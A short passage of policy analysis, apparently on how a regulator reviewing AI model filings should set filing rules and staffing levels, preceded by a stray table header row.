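| Counts of all files | Shows whether quality follows the wait | Shows how much work refusals save | Shows which requirements applicants misunderstand |

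If delay causes poor files, the office should hire first and worry less about penalties, since files will improve once developers have no reason to file early. If poor files cause the delay, two teams and strict filing rules would be cheaper than three teams. Strict rules would do the most damage if unclear standards cause the poor files, because the office would be punishing developers for failing to guess what it wanted. Under a voluntary system, some of them would stop filing.

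The published definition and the full counts are worth having in every case and take little work. The same is true of the fast check, as long as it enforces only what the definition requires. Registering the model's weights is also worthwhile, because reviewers need to know what they are testing whatever the cause of poor files.

Hiring is harder to postpone until the cause is known. Reviewers may take up to two years to train, so an office that waited for its first return rates would be short of staff for most of its first three years. Those rates will probably be high, given that FDA was still returning 71% of generic drug reviews two years after fees began. It would be safer to hire for a return rate of 40% and try to reduce it to 10%. If the files are good, the third team will have time to run the meetings, test randomly chosen updated models and keep the definition up to date.
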